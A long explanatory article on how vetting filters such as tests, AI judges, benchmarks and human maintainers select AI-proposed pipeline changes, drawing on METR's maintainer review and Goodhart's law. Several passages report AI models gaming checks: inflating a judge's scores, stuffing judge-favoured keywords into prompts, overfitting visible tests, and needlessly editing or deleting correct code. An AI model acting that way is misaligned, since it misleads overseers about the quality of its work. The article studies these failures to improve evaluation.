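# What vetting filters select for when AI systems propose changes to AI pipelines

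## How a filter on proposed changes selects

AI systems now write much of the code, training data and training recipes that developers use to build later AI systems. That material and its evaluations make up a *pipeline*. A *proposal* is a change to the pipeline that an AI system submits for adoption. Before adoption, a proposal must pass a *filter*, which may be a test suite, a benchmark score, a second AI model acting as reviewer, a person, or several of these in a row. No filter measures exactly what the developer wants, so an approved change may be an improvement or may only have features that help it pass the filter, and the approval looks the same in both cases. Researchers in medicine and management science faced this problem long before AI researchers did, and they worked out much of the mathematics.

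### From proposal to adoption

A coding agent (a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands) might be asked to speed up the data-loading step of a training run. The agent edits a few dozen lines and runs the project's unit tests, short programs that call the code with fixed inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. If a test fails, it edits again. Once the tests pass, it opens a pull request, which submits the change for review before it is merged into the project's main version. An AI reviewer may comment, and the agent may respond with more edits. A human maintainer then merges the change or closes the pull request. If the change affects how a model learns, the team may also train a small model with it and compare benchmark scores before changing how it trains a large one.

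These filters err in different ways. A test suite normally returns the same result for the same code, so it misses a bug outside its coverage every time. An AI reviewer's judgment can vary between runs and can depend on how the change is described. A benchmark score includes noise from the training run. A maintainer knows things about the project that no test covers, but has limited time, and has less of it for each change as the number of merged changes grows.

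Records of human decisions are hard to interpret. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes by coding agents, found that merged fixes closed in a median of 1.2 hours and rejected ones in 24.3, with 49% of merges decided within the first hour. A quick merge may mean a careless reviewer or an obviously correct fix. Rejections are even harder to interpret, because some are not evidence about the code. One fix by the agent Copilot was rejected after 17 hours without a review or a comment. A pull request by another agent, Devin, closed one second after Devin posted that it was closing the request for inactivity.

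### Good changes and approved changes

An approved change is one that the filter passed. A good change does what the task called for without doing damage elsewhere. For example, it fixes the bug, or it introduces a training method that produces a better model. Nobody can observe directly whether a change is good, so finding out requires an *independent check*, a later measure of the approved change that played no part in approving it. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025), for example, refines code against model-generated tests, then runs it on the benchmark's own tests. An independent check is a *held-out test* when it consists of test items that the proposer never saw and could not optimise for.

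A *false approval* is a bad change that the filter approves, and a *false rejection* is a good change that it rejects. *Precision* is the share of approved changes that are good.

Independent checks make mistakes too. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) had coding agents revise faulty pull requests, and 748 runs received verdicts from both a scorer and a separate rule checker. In 24 runs, only the checker reported the defect gone. In 15, only the scorer did, and 4 of those were due to an error in one of the checker's rules. The two therefore disagreed in about 5% of runs, which matters little if the measured effect is large but a great deal if it is only a few percentage points.

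Low precision, or precision that falls as *selection pressure* rises, would show that a filter selects for approval. Selection pressure is how strongly proposals are pushed towards passing, and it comes in three strengths. It is weakest when a developer filters fixed proposals, giving each a single verdict. It is stronger when the developer lets the proposer search against the filter, with many candidates, retries or revisions. It is strongest when the developer trains the proposer on the filter's verdicts, so that past verdicts shape all its later proposals.

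Falling precision is more informative than low precision. Precision may be low only because few of the proposals were good to begin with, and a filter can still be useful on a bad batch. A filter is working if its precision is well above the share of incoming proposals that were good and stays there as the pressure increases.

### One verdict each

Suppose that 30 of 100 proposals are good, and that the filter passes 95% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones. On average it approves 28.5 good changes and 14 bad ones, which more than doubles the share of good changes, from 30% to 67%. But even though the filter rejects four out of five bad proposals, a third of the changes that enter the pipeline are bad.

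The same filter's precision also depends on the base rate, the share of incoming proposals that are good. Its precision is 95% when 80 of the 100 proposals are good, but 20% when only 5 are. The error rates that developers usually measure are therefore not enough to determine a filter's precision.

*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) applies this arithmetic to science, with the significance test as the filter. Let R be the ratio of true to false hypotheses under test, 1 − β the chance that a study gives a positive result for a true hypothesis, and α the chance that it does so for a false one. The share of positive findings that are true is (1 − β)R / (R − βR + α). With R = 30/70, β = 0.05 and α = 0.2, this share is again 67%.

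A second filter helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. Passing the 42.5 approved changes through such a filter, with the same error rates, raises precision to 91%. Similarly, *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) argues that replication raises the share of scientific findings that are true.

AI reviewers often fail to meet that condition. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, fool at least six of eight AI judges. It also shows that, given plenty of candidates, a majority vote lowers precision when it multiplies false approvals by a larger factor than correct ones. Suppose that a quarter of the bad proposals each have an 80% chance of fooling any given judge, and the rest never do. A single judge passes 20% of bad proposals.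 A majority of three passes 22%, and precision falls from 67% to 66%; with a very large panel it falls to 63%. If the judges' errors were independent, a majority of three would instead raise precision to 80%. The paper found that real AI judges met the harmful condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions, so adding reviewers can lower precision on some tasks and still be useful on others.

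### Searching against the filter

If every proposal gets up to five tries, with an independent verdict each time, a bad proposal fails all five with probability 0.8 to the fifth power, or 33%, so 67% of bad proposals get through. The filter then passes 47 bad changes and 30 good ones, and precision falls to 39%. With unlimited tries, everything passes and precision returns to 30%, the same as with no filter. Ioannidis gives the same calculation for several teams testing one hypothesis. In his example of a search for schizophrenia genes, a positive finding from a single study has a 12 in 10,000 probability of being true. If ten teams try and one of them reports a finding, the probability drops to 1.5 in 10,000.

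The assumption of independence suits an AI reviewer whose verdict varies from run to run. A deterministic test suite gives unchanged code the same result every time, so resubmitting it gains nothing and precision stays at 67%.

More often an agent submits a fresh attempt at the same task. Let s be the probability that the filter accepts an attempt, and a the probability that an attempt is both accepted and correct. If the agent makes N attempts and hands in a random one of those accepted, Iyengar's formula gives the chance of handing in a correct answer as (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N). The second factor approaches 1 as N grows. The first is the filter's precision, which does not depend on N. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) conclude in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that a weak model cannot catch up with a strong one by retrying, whatever the budget, if the strong model's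 single attempt is right more often than the weak model's accepted attempts.

So far, extra attempts have not changed the share of passing changes that are good, but they lower it when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with 55% of attempts good, and half are hard, with 5% good, so that the average is still 30%. With one attempt per task, 67% of passing changes are good, the same as before. This falls to 57% with up to five attempts per task, stopping at the first that passes, and to 53% with unlimited attempts. Easy tasks pass early, so the extra attempts go mostly to hard ones, where most passing changes are bad. With five attempts, the developer gets about 50 good changes per hundred tasks, up from 28.5, but the number of bad ones rises from 14 to 37.

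Stroebl and colleagues measured this on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, using its ordinary tests as the filter and a much larger suite as the independent check. False approvals became more frequent with more attempts, steeply for some models, such as Llama-3.1-70B, and gently for others. They could not explain the difference. When they set the penalty for a false approval at four times the reward for a correct answer, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computing power was free.

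Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found the same trend in mathematics training data. They sorted problems by how many attempts it took to get an answer past the verifier, then had human experts re-mark the answers that passed. The experts found that 28% of these were false approvals at two attempts, 35% at three to four, and 49% at five to eight. Two AI judges marking the same answers put the five-to-eight figure at 24% and 13%. Their estimates also rose with the number of attempts, but they missed at least half the errors, which is a reason for caution when the independent check is itself a language model.

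The discussion so far leaves out what an agent can learn from a rejection. *ExecCritic* (2026) describes a loop in which an agent writes a patch, runs it against a fixed test written by a model, sees the result, and can then revise the patch up to five times. The official tests stay hidden. The controller automatically submits the first version that passes, whether or not it repairs the code.

To work out how much repair would make such a loop harmless, we can assume that each rejection of a bad proposal among the earlier 100 leads to a real repair with some fixed probability. Otherwise the revised version is still bad and again has a 20% chance of passing.

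| Chance that a revision repairs the change | Good changes approved | Bad changes approved | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single try, no revision | 28.5 | 14.0 | 67% |
| Five tries, 0% | 30.0 | 47.1 | 39% |
| Five tries, 10% | 44.5 | 40.3 | 52% |
| Five tries, 30% | 64.3 | 30.1 | 68% |
| Five tries, 50% | 75.4 | 23.1 | 77% |

The break-even point is a little under 30%. Above it, revision improves precision and multiplies the number of good changes, which is why developers build these loops. The table's weak assumption is that the 20% stays constant. An agent that learns from its rejections what the filter checks will get more changes through without repairing them, which raises the break-even point.

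*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reports *reward hacking*, earning a high score in a way that the score's designers did not intend, in a model that nobody had trained or told to do so. The model acted as both author and judge, in separate roles with the same written rubric, and revised each of 23 college-application essays over five rounds. Human annotators, who never saw two versions of the same essay, scored the results. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. A copy of the judge that saw each essay without the earlier exchange gave scores close to the human ones, so the inflation came from the exchange. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and it was no longer statistically significant when author and judge saw different amounts of the history.

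Revision can also spoil good work. *Fixed or Deleted?* included five pull requests with nothing wrong in them. Agents asked to review and fix them edited the code anyway in 64% of runs with Claude Haiku, 80% with Claude Fable and 100% with Claude Sonnet, and Fable deleted the feature in 5 of its 25 runs. When an external checker ran first and reported nothing to fix, the agents left the change alone in all 75 runs. Five pull requests is a small sample, but the difference is large, and it supports using a filter that rarely rejects good changes.

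### Adopting the best score

Many pipelines rank candidates and adopt the winner instead of passing or failing each one. For instance, a study of automated alignment researchers reports the best result from about 150 methods. Such a score needs interpretation even when nobody has cheated.

Suppose each of 150 candidates has a score equal to its true quality plus an error, where quality and error are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The scores then have variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 150 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.65, so the highest score averages 2.65 × 1.41, or about 3.75. Because quality and error have the same distribution, each accounts for half of that score on average, and the winner's true quality averages about 1.87.

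In general, a candidate's expected quality is its score multiplied by the share of total variance that comes from quality. If the winner is measured again with fresh error, its score will average 1.87, half the original, even though the benchmark has no flaw and the agent did not game it. Selection still helped, because a random candidate averages 0 and the noisy filter achieved about 70% of the 2.65 that a perfect filter would have found.

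Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Their simplest illustration has three options, all worth exactly zero, whose estimates are unbiased and have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. The shortfall is smaller when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the paper puts the expected shortfall at 0.54 when the true values lie one unit apart and 0.07 when they lie three apart, replacing the 0.22 and 0.00 first printed. Their Bayesian remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, then compare the options. This lowers expectations without changing the winner if every option has the same prior and error variance, but it can also change the winner if some estimates are noisier than others.

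The factor of one half depends on the normal distribution, whose extreme values are very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers heavy-tailed error, which is occasionally enormous. It models a filter that accepts anything scoring above a threshold, and then raises the threshold. If quality has no upper limit and the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, the expected quality of what passes grows without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality's tail is sufficiently lighter, the expected quality of what passes falls back to the average of the unfiltered pool, because a very high score is almost always due to an extreme error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that the tail of the discrepancy determines the outcome, and distinguishes over-optimisation that is merely useless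 for the true goal from over-optimisation that harms it.

Even a finite tail can do harm. If the earlier example also has a scoring bug that adds 10 to the score of 1 candidate in 100, regardless of quality, there is a 78% chance that at least one of 150 candidates triggers it and wins. The winner's average quality drops from 1.87 to about 0.64. With only 15 candidates and the same bug, it would be 1.06, so searching ten times as many candidates makes the adopted change worse on average.

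It is less clear how often real filters are like this. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models (models that learn to score answers as people would) and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. The reassuring part of their result also requires error and quality to be independent, and they say this seems not to hold in practice.

### The forms of Goodhart's law

These effects are examples of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) starts from a rule that admits whatever scores above a threshold, as a filter does, and divides the law into four mechanisms.

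*Regressional* Goodhart is the same effect as the optimizer's curse. Selecting on a noisy score means selecting partly on noise. This happens every time a team adopts the training recipe with the highest benchmark score out of 150.

In *extremal* Goodhart, the score tracks quality over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional form to interpolating and the extremal form to extrapolating, and warns that the score can stop tracking quality with little or no notice. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives a pipeline example, test coverage, which is the share of code lines that the tests run. At ordinary levels, higher coverage goes with better testing, but an agent told to maximise it writes tests that run every line without checking anything.

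*Causal* Goodhart arises when a score correlates with quality without causing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher. Selecting training data by that score then yields longer answers that are no more informative.

The *adversarial* form requires a second party that acts on the score, either for its own ends or because someone has rewarded it for doing so. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) did not study this form because the models in its experiments were too weak for such strategies. By 2026 it was appearing in ordinary engineering. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports on agents that improve their own prompts in a loop. Runs that had exploited the check scored 47 out of 47 on a contract-analysis suite, but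 the same skill scored 68.1% in a clean sandbox without tools. In another loop, an agent found that the AI judge gave weight to certain keywords. Without breaking any rule, it rewrote the prompt so that every answer opened with a preamble that was full of those keywords but added nothing to the answer.

Manheim and Garrabrant note that the forms often occur together, and real cases can be hard to sort. The distinction matters most when choosing an independent check. Rerunning the same benchmark with new random seeds exposes regressional error but not the other three forms. For example, tests that check nothing will still have high coverage on a second run.

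### Training the proposer on the verdicts

Training on the filter's verdicts changes the proposer, which search does not, and can make it better or worse. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to each problem, a checker scores them, and an update makes the answers that scored above the average for that problem more likely.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled how a noisy checker affects this process. The outcome depends on J, the pass rate of good answers minus the pass rate of bad ones. The share of bad answers, p, changes at a rate of −η(J/σ)p²(1 − p)², where η is the learning rate and σ is the spread of the rewards. Since η, σ and p²(1 − p)² are all positive, the bad share shrinks towards zero when J is positive, with noise only slowing the decline, and bad answers take over when J is negative. In experiments with a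 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks, with artificial noise in the rewards, the switch between these outcomes occurred where the theory predicts.

For the filter in the running example, J is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. Because J is positive, training on the filter's verdicts should raise both the share of good proposals and the filter's precision. If the share rose from 30% to 60%, precision would rise from 67% to 88% with no change to the filter. This is the best theoretical argument for relying on an imperfect filter, and it is the opposite of what the retry example seemed to show.

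It assumes that bad answers of every kind are equally likely to pass. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested checkers with systematic errors, such as one that wrongly approves answers containing the word "python". When the trick always worked, training collapsed. When it worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the model stopped exploiting it and learned almost normally. Other triggers led to a plateau below the best result. The damage therefore depends on whether a particular kind of bad answer reliably passes, which an average error rate does not measure.

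Ordinary test suites have reliable weaknesses, since the same wrong program passes the same weak test every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the effect of these weaknesses on training in an experiment with preregistered main analyses. Two groups of identical 1.5-billion-parameter models were trained on the same 250 short Python tasks. One group's reward came from the original tests, about three per task, and the other's came from roughly a hundred extra tests per task. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, and close to half of the false approvals they rewarded were for code that was really wrong. However, the group with the stronger tests finished only 0.2 points ahead on held-out tasks, with an upper bound of 0.75. False approvals were present from the first steps and did not increase. Zhang interprets this to mean that training kept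 errors the model already made and taught it no new exploits. This is encouraging for filters, but the experiment used small models, short tasks and 400 training steps, and Zhang does not claim that the result extends beyond those conditions.

The result was worse when an AI judge replaced the tests. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model for five rounds on its own verdicts about its own answers. Its approval rate held near 90% while held-out accuracy stayed flat. Training with the same algorithm and data, but rewarding exact matches with the known answer, raised accuracy by 3 points without inflating approval. Judges from other model families did not fix the problem. After the first round, judges from all three families accepted answers to 255 questions where they had not all accepted the earlier answer. For 117 of those questions, no judge had accepted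 the earlier one. The effect varied with the judge's initial leniency, and was weaker in a Llama model that at first passed only 13% of its own wrong answers, compared with 65% for the main model.

Errors can also carry over from one round of a pipeline to the next. *NOVA* (2026) models a system that keeps every item its verifier accepts and generates new items based on those it has kept. A false approval in that system adds one bad item and makes similar items more likely in later rounds, when the same verifier may wrongly accept them for the same reason. Tying later generation to a fixed reference distribution limits how far generation drifts, but the wrongly approved items stay in the collection.

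## Test-passing patches reviewed by project maintainers

Automatic bug-repair programs came before language models that write code, and their developers used test suites as the filter. GenProg, one of the best known, starts with a buggy program and a test suite that it does not fully pass. It deletes and copies statements, favours versions that pass more tests, and offers any version that passes all of them as a fix. In 2012 its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source programs.

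Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, examined the 414 patches GenProg had produced and found that only 110 gave the right output on the test suite. Many test scripts checked only whether the program exited without reporting an error. The test script for the programming language PHP was itself written in PHP and ran on the patched copy, so a patch that broke PHP could also crash the script, and the harness counted the crash as a pass. Only 5 of the 414 patches were correct, and they covered 2 of the 105 bugs. Those 5 made up less than 5% of the 110 patches that gave the right output.

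Of those 110 patches, 104 amounted to a single deletion of functionality, such as removing a block of code or returning early from a function. They passed because the tests had gaps. Typically, one test triggered a bug in a feature that no other test used. Removing the feature made that test pass just as repairing it would, and a removal is much easier to find by search. In the image library libtiff, one test exposed an integer overflow check that fired when it should not, and no test covered the cases where it should fire. The patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole that attackers could use to run their own code. Patches for the compression tool gzip left it unable to decompress non-empty files.

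To see how much GenProg's more elaborate search contributed, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a program that can only remove functionality. Kali found test-passing patches for 27 of the bugs and correct patches for 3, while GenProg found test-passing patches for 18 and correct patches for 2. They also reran GenProg with repaired scripts and extra tests that exposed each bad patch. GenProg produced 13 new patches, all wrong, and after they added tests for those, it produced none. This is an extreme case of the base-rate problem, because the better filter stopped the bad patches but there were hardly any good ones to let through. A better proposer helped more. On the same set of bugs, Prophet, which ranks candidate patches by features learned from successful human fixes, produced correct patches for 14.

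### METR's blinded review

Language models write much better patches than GenProg did, so its failure is weak evidence about theirs. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a more relevant comparison. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives the text of an issue and the code from before the fix, but never sees the tests. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, a patch has to pass one set of tests that checks whether it solves the issue and another that checks whether it has broken unrelated code.

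METR recruited four active maintainers: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests on GitHub and either accepted each one or requested changes. They were not told whether a person or a model had written it. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The main analysis covers the patches that passed the benchmark's tests and assumes that maintainers would reject any that failed. The maintainers' reviews therefore serve as an independent check on the tests, which are the filter. Selection pressure was minimal because each agent submitted one patch per issue and could not see the tests.

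The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treats 68% as the highest acceptance rate a model could reasonably reach and divides every model's rate by it, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points below the test scores (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points before it.

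These two gaps determine the average rates. If G is the share of attempts that pass the tests and M is the share that maintainers accept, then G − M = 34.9 and G − M/0.68 = 24.2, so G is about 58% and M is about 23%. The maintainers accepted about 39% of the patches that passed, or about 58% after the adjustment. METR's summary is that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches.

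Dividing by 0.68 to get the share of good patches assumes that maintainers accept 68% of good patches and no bad ones. If they also accept 10% of bad ones, the share of good patches among those that passed the tests is (0.39 − 0.10)/(0.68 − 0.10), or 50%. If they accept 20%, it is 40%. The estimate could also be too low. METR acknowledges that maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of the projects. If maintainers would accept only 55% of good patches they had never seen, and no bad ones, the share is 71%.

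The baseline is also imprecise because it rests on 47 patches, and METR's standard errors do not include that uncertainty. A 95% interval around the 68% baseline runs from about 55% to 81%, which puts the gap between 16 and 30 points. The gap would disappear only if maintainers rejected about three in five good patches, so it seems real, though its size is uncertain.

The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so their larger gaps could reflect either stricter maintainers or tests that miss more problems.

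### Reasons for rejection

Maintainers gave a main reason for most rejections. Some patches did not solve the issue or had bugs, some broke other code, and some worked but were verbose or did not follow the project's standards. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. The next model, Claude Opus 4, was accepted hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the failures shifted from failing the tests to poor code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality, and GPT-5's code quality was clearly worse than that of the Anthropic models.

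A patch that does not fix the bug is a false approval by any standard, but one that fixes it in an awkward style is harder to classify, because a developer who wanted only a working fix might be happy with it. METR's second measure, maintainers' estimates of how far each patch had come towards being mergeable, helps separate these cases. About 85% of the human patches reached 80% or more. Counting every patch that reached 80% as a success reduces the unadjusted gap from 34.9 points to 23.8. Roughly a third of the original gap therefore came from patches that maintainers considered nearly ready, and the rest from patches with more serious faults.

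Poor style can cause problems that no test of present behaviour would reveal. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a C++ project, where the task was to write a helper function for printing warnings and use it throughout the code. Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line of a long warning and sent the rest straight to the error stream. The output was identical, but if someone later changed where the helper sends its output, the warning would be split in two. The benchmark counts this as a reason not to merge the patch.

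### Whether the gap is growing

METR's data provide weak evidence that tests overstate quality more with each new model. The maintainers' adjusted scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores (standard error 5.5), a difference that is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. A growing gap would be more worrying than a constant one, because it would mean that part of the newer models' improvement was in passing tests rather than in the quality of their patches.

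The estimate comes from a straight line fitted to five models, so each model strongly affects it. Leaving out GPT-5, which was not the best model on the benchmark when it was released, cuts the difference to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The estimate also varies by project, with the gap widening for Sphinx and pytest but narrowing for scikit-learn.

METR also converted the scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time.

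| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The left column rises with every model, while the right one shows no obvious trend. Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* looked at METR's merge rates on their own and questioned whether they had improved at all, but five noisy points can't settle that. Most of the benchmark's tasks are short, so METR had to extrapolate to get these horizons, and its interval for the difference in doubling time runs from −158 months to 2 months. METR's only firm conclusion is that tests give a much longer horizon than maintainers do.

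### One attempt, old models

METR says its results don't establish a limit on what agents can do. The agents had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors normally revise a pull request after a maintainer comments on it. Better prompting might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The human versions of the fixes changed only about 17 lines on average, so the results may not apply to larger changes.

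The review differed from ordinary code review in other ways. Because the code was in its historical state, maintainers had no continuous integration, the automated system that runs a project's tests and style checks on each pull request. METR told them instead that the patches had passed an automated grader, which may have made them more trusting. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

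The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the blinded review with models from 2026. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, argues that even a tenfold gap does not last long when capabilities double every three to six months. At that rate, agents would make up the sevenfold difference that METR found for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 8 to 17 months. This forecast covers only when agents will satisfy maintainers on tasks whose tests they could already pass in 2025. Their test results will also have improved by then, so the tests could still overstate their abilities by the same factor.

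The closest thing to newer data is FrontierCode, from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Cognition built it partly because of METR's finding. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects listed the conditions a solution to each task must meet before they would merge it, and a solution that fails any condition scores zero. Unit tests check some conditions and a language model checks others. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set of 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. On Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a harder version released in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. Solutions that meet every condition can still lose points for style, so the share that a maintainer would merge should be somewhat higher than these scores. The results suggest that strong models still often fall short of maintainers' standards on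 difficult work. They do not show how many of the failing solutions would have passed an ordinary test suite, which a comparison with METR's finding would require.

*What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (de Icaza, 2026) gives a more encouraging account from a maintainer. De Icaza estimates that AI plays some part in about 80% of the pull requests to his terminal library. He writes that over the past year, AI fixes went from plainly wrong or superficial to roughly right. This is one person's impression of one project, but it concerns recent models and contributors who can respond to comments.

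### Maintainers as a second noisy filter

The maintainers' decisions in METR's study are an imperfect standard for judging the tests. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human patches, even though all 47 had already been merged. Project standards may have changed since the original merges, and different reviewers want different things. The maintainers put the average human patch about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so much of the disagreement was probably over finishing touches.

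Outside a blinded study, maintainers respond to more than the code. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a 2014 analysis of 659,501 pull requests, which found that an author's social connection to the maintainers raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did. Vanderose (2026) studied pull requests that maintainers had flagged as low-quality AI output in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*. The maintainers gave no reason for most of the flags, and the reasons they did give ranged from failed builds to "looks AI to me". METR's blinding should have removed much of this prejudice, though a maintainer can sometimes recognise a model by its style.

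Maintainers also approve changes that need fixing later. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) compares 6,774 merged pull requests by coding agents with 5,044 by people in the same projects over the same period. The odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes. Maintainers may have been equally strict with both groups, since a lower base rate of good proposals from agents would also produce this difference.

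The maintainers' verdicts still have some value as an independent check. The maintainers examined things that the tests could not, and they accepted human patches much more often than AI patches that had passed the same tests. Their review is best treated as a second filter with its own errors, since they probably rejected some good patches.

### Tests that reject valid patches

Test suites also reject correct patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of the tasks (about 82, or 16% of the benchmark's 500), even though three experts had already checked every task when OpenAI assembled the benchmark. OpenAI chose tasks that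 its model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the rest of the benchmark.

The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required one particular implementation. In a task from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before any test of its behaviour runs. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. One such task was based on a pull request to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three issues. The tests cover all three but the description mentions only one, so models often fixed the described issue and still failed.

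Tests like these can also pass a patch from a model that has seen the answer and reject an equally good one from a model that has not. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. This differs from deliberately writing a patch to satisfy the tests, which requires an agent that can see the tests or guess what they check.

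OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Overly strict tests and incomplete prompts were again among the main problems, but some tests were too weak and let incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers considered weak tests the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in a review led by AI agents. The best models were by then passing 80.3% of tasks, so if 30% of tasks are broken, at least a tenth of the benchmark must be broken tasks that a model passed.

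A LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, describes a test that code can pass only by reproducing a bug. In the software project flipt, someone had implemented the operator "is not one of" so that it behaved like "is one of", and the benchmark kept the tests from before the fix. Those tests require the operator to return "false" when 3 is checked against a list that does not contain it, so an agent fails if it implements the operator correctly.

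Datacurve, the company behind a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, tried to measure both kinds of error. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*, Datacurve ran ten model configurations three times each on 30 SWE-Bench Pro tasks and used a language model to judge the patches. The benchmark's tests accepted 8.5% of wrong patches and rejected 24% of correct ones. If 30% of incoming patches were correct, a filter with those error rates would have a precision of 79%, well above the 58% from METR's data. However, the language model judged only whether a patch solved the problem, while METR's maintainers judged whether they would merge it. Datacurve also had a commercial interest in the result.

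False rejections, where tests fail a valid patch, matter for METR's result because METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. METR checked this by having maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and the tests had rejected valid work on only one issue. OpenAI's audit suggests a much larger problem, but it examined whether a task's tests could reject a valid solution, and a patch that fails a faulty test may still be bad. METR's sample was small and not random, and even a random sample with one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. If maintainers would have accepted 19% of the failing patches, the adjusted gap would shrink from 24 percentage points to about 12. The 39% acceptance rate for passing patches would not change, because it excludes failing patches.

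## Coding agents that work towards visible tests

The agents in METR's maintainer study never saw the tests. In ordinary use, a coding agent can usually read the tests and keep editing until they all pass, sometimes by writing code that works only for those tests.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Each of its 30 tasks is to write a complete program, ranging from a JSON parser with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent receives a written specification, some starter code and a visible test suite that checks the specified features one at a time. A second, hidden suite checks the same features in combination. In the SQL database task, for example, visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test may need all three in one query.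 The reference solution passes both suites, so the two do not conflict.

The gap is the percentage of visible tests that a program passes minus the percentage of held-out tests that it passes. The agents were Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source tool OpenCode with several cheaper models. An outer search program called the agent repeatedly and chose which version of the code to develop further. Almost every combination passed nearly all the visible tests, but the held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code's average gap was between 43 and 48 percentage points under all three search methods that Zhao and colleagues tried.

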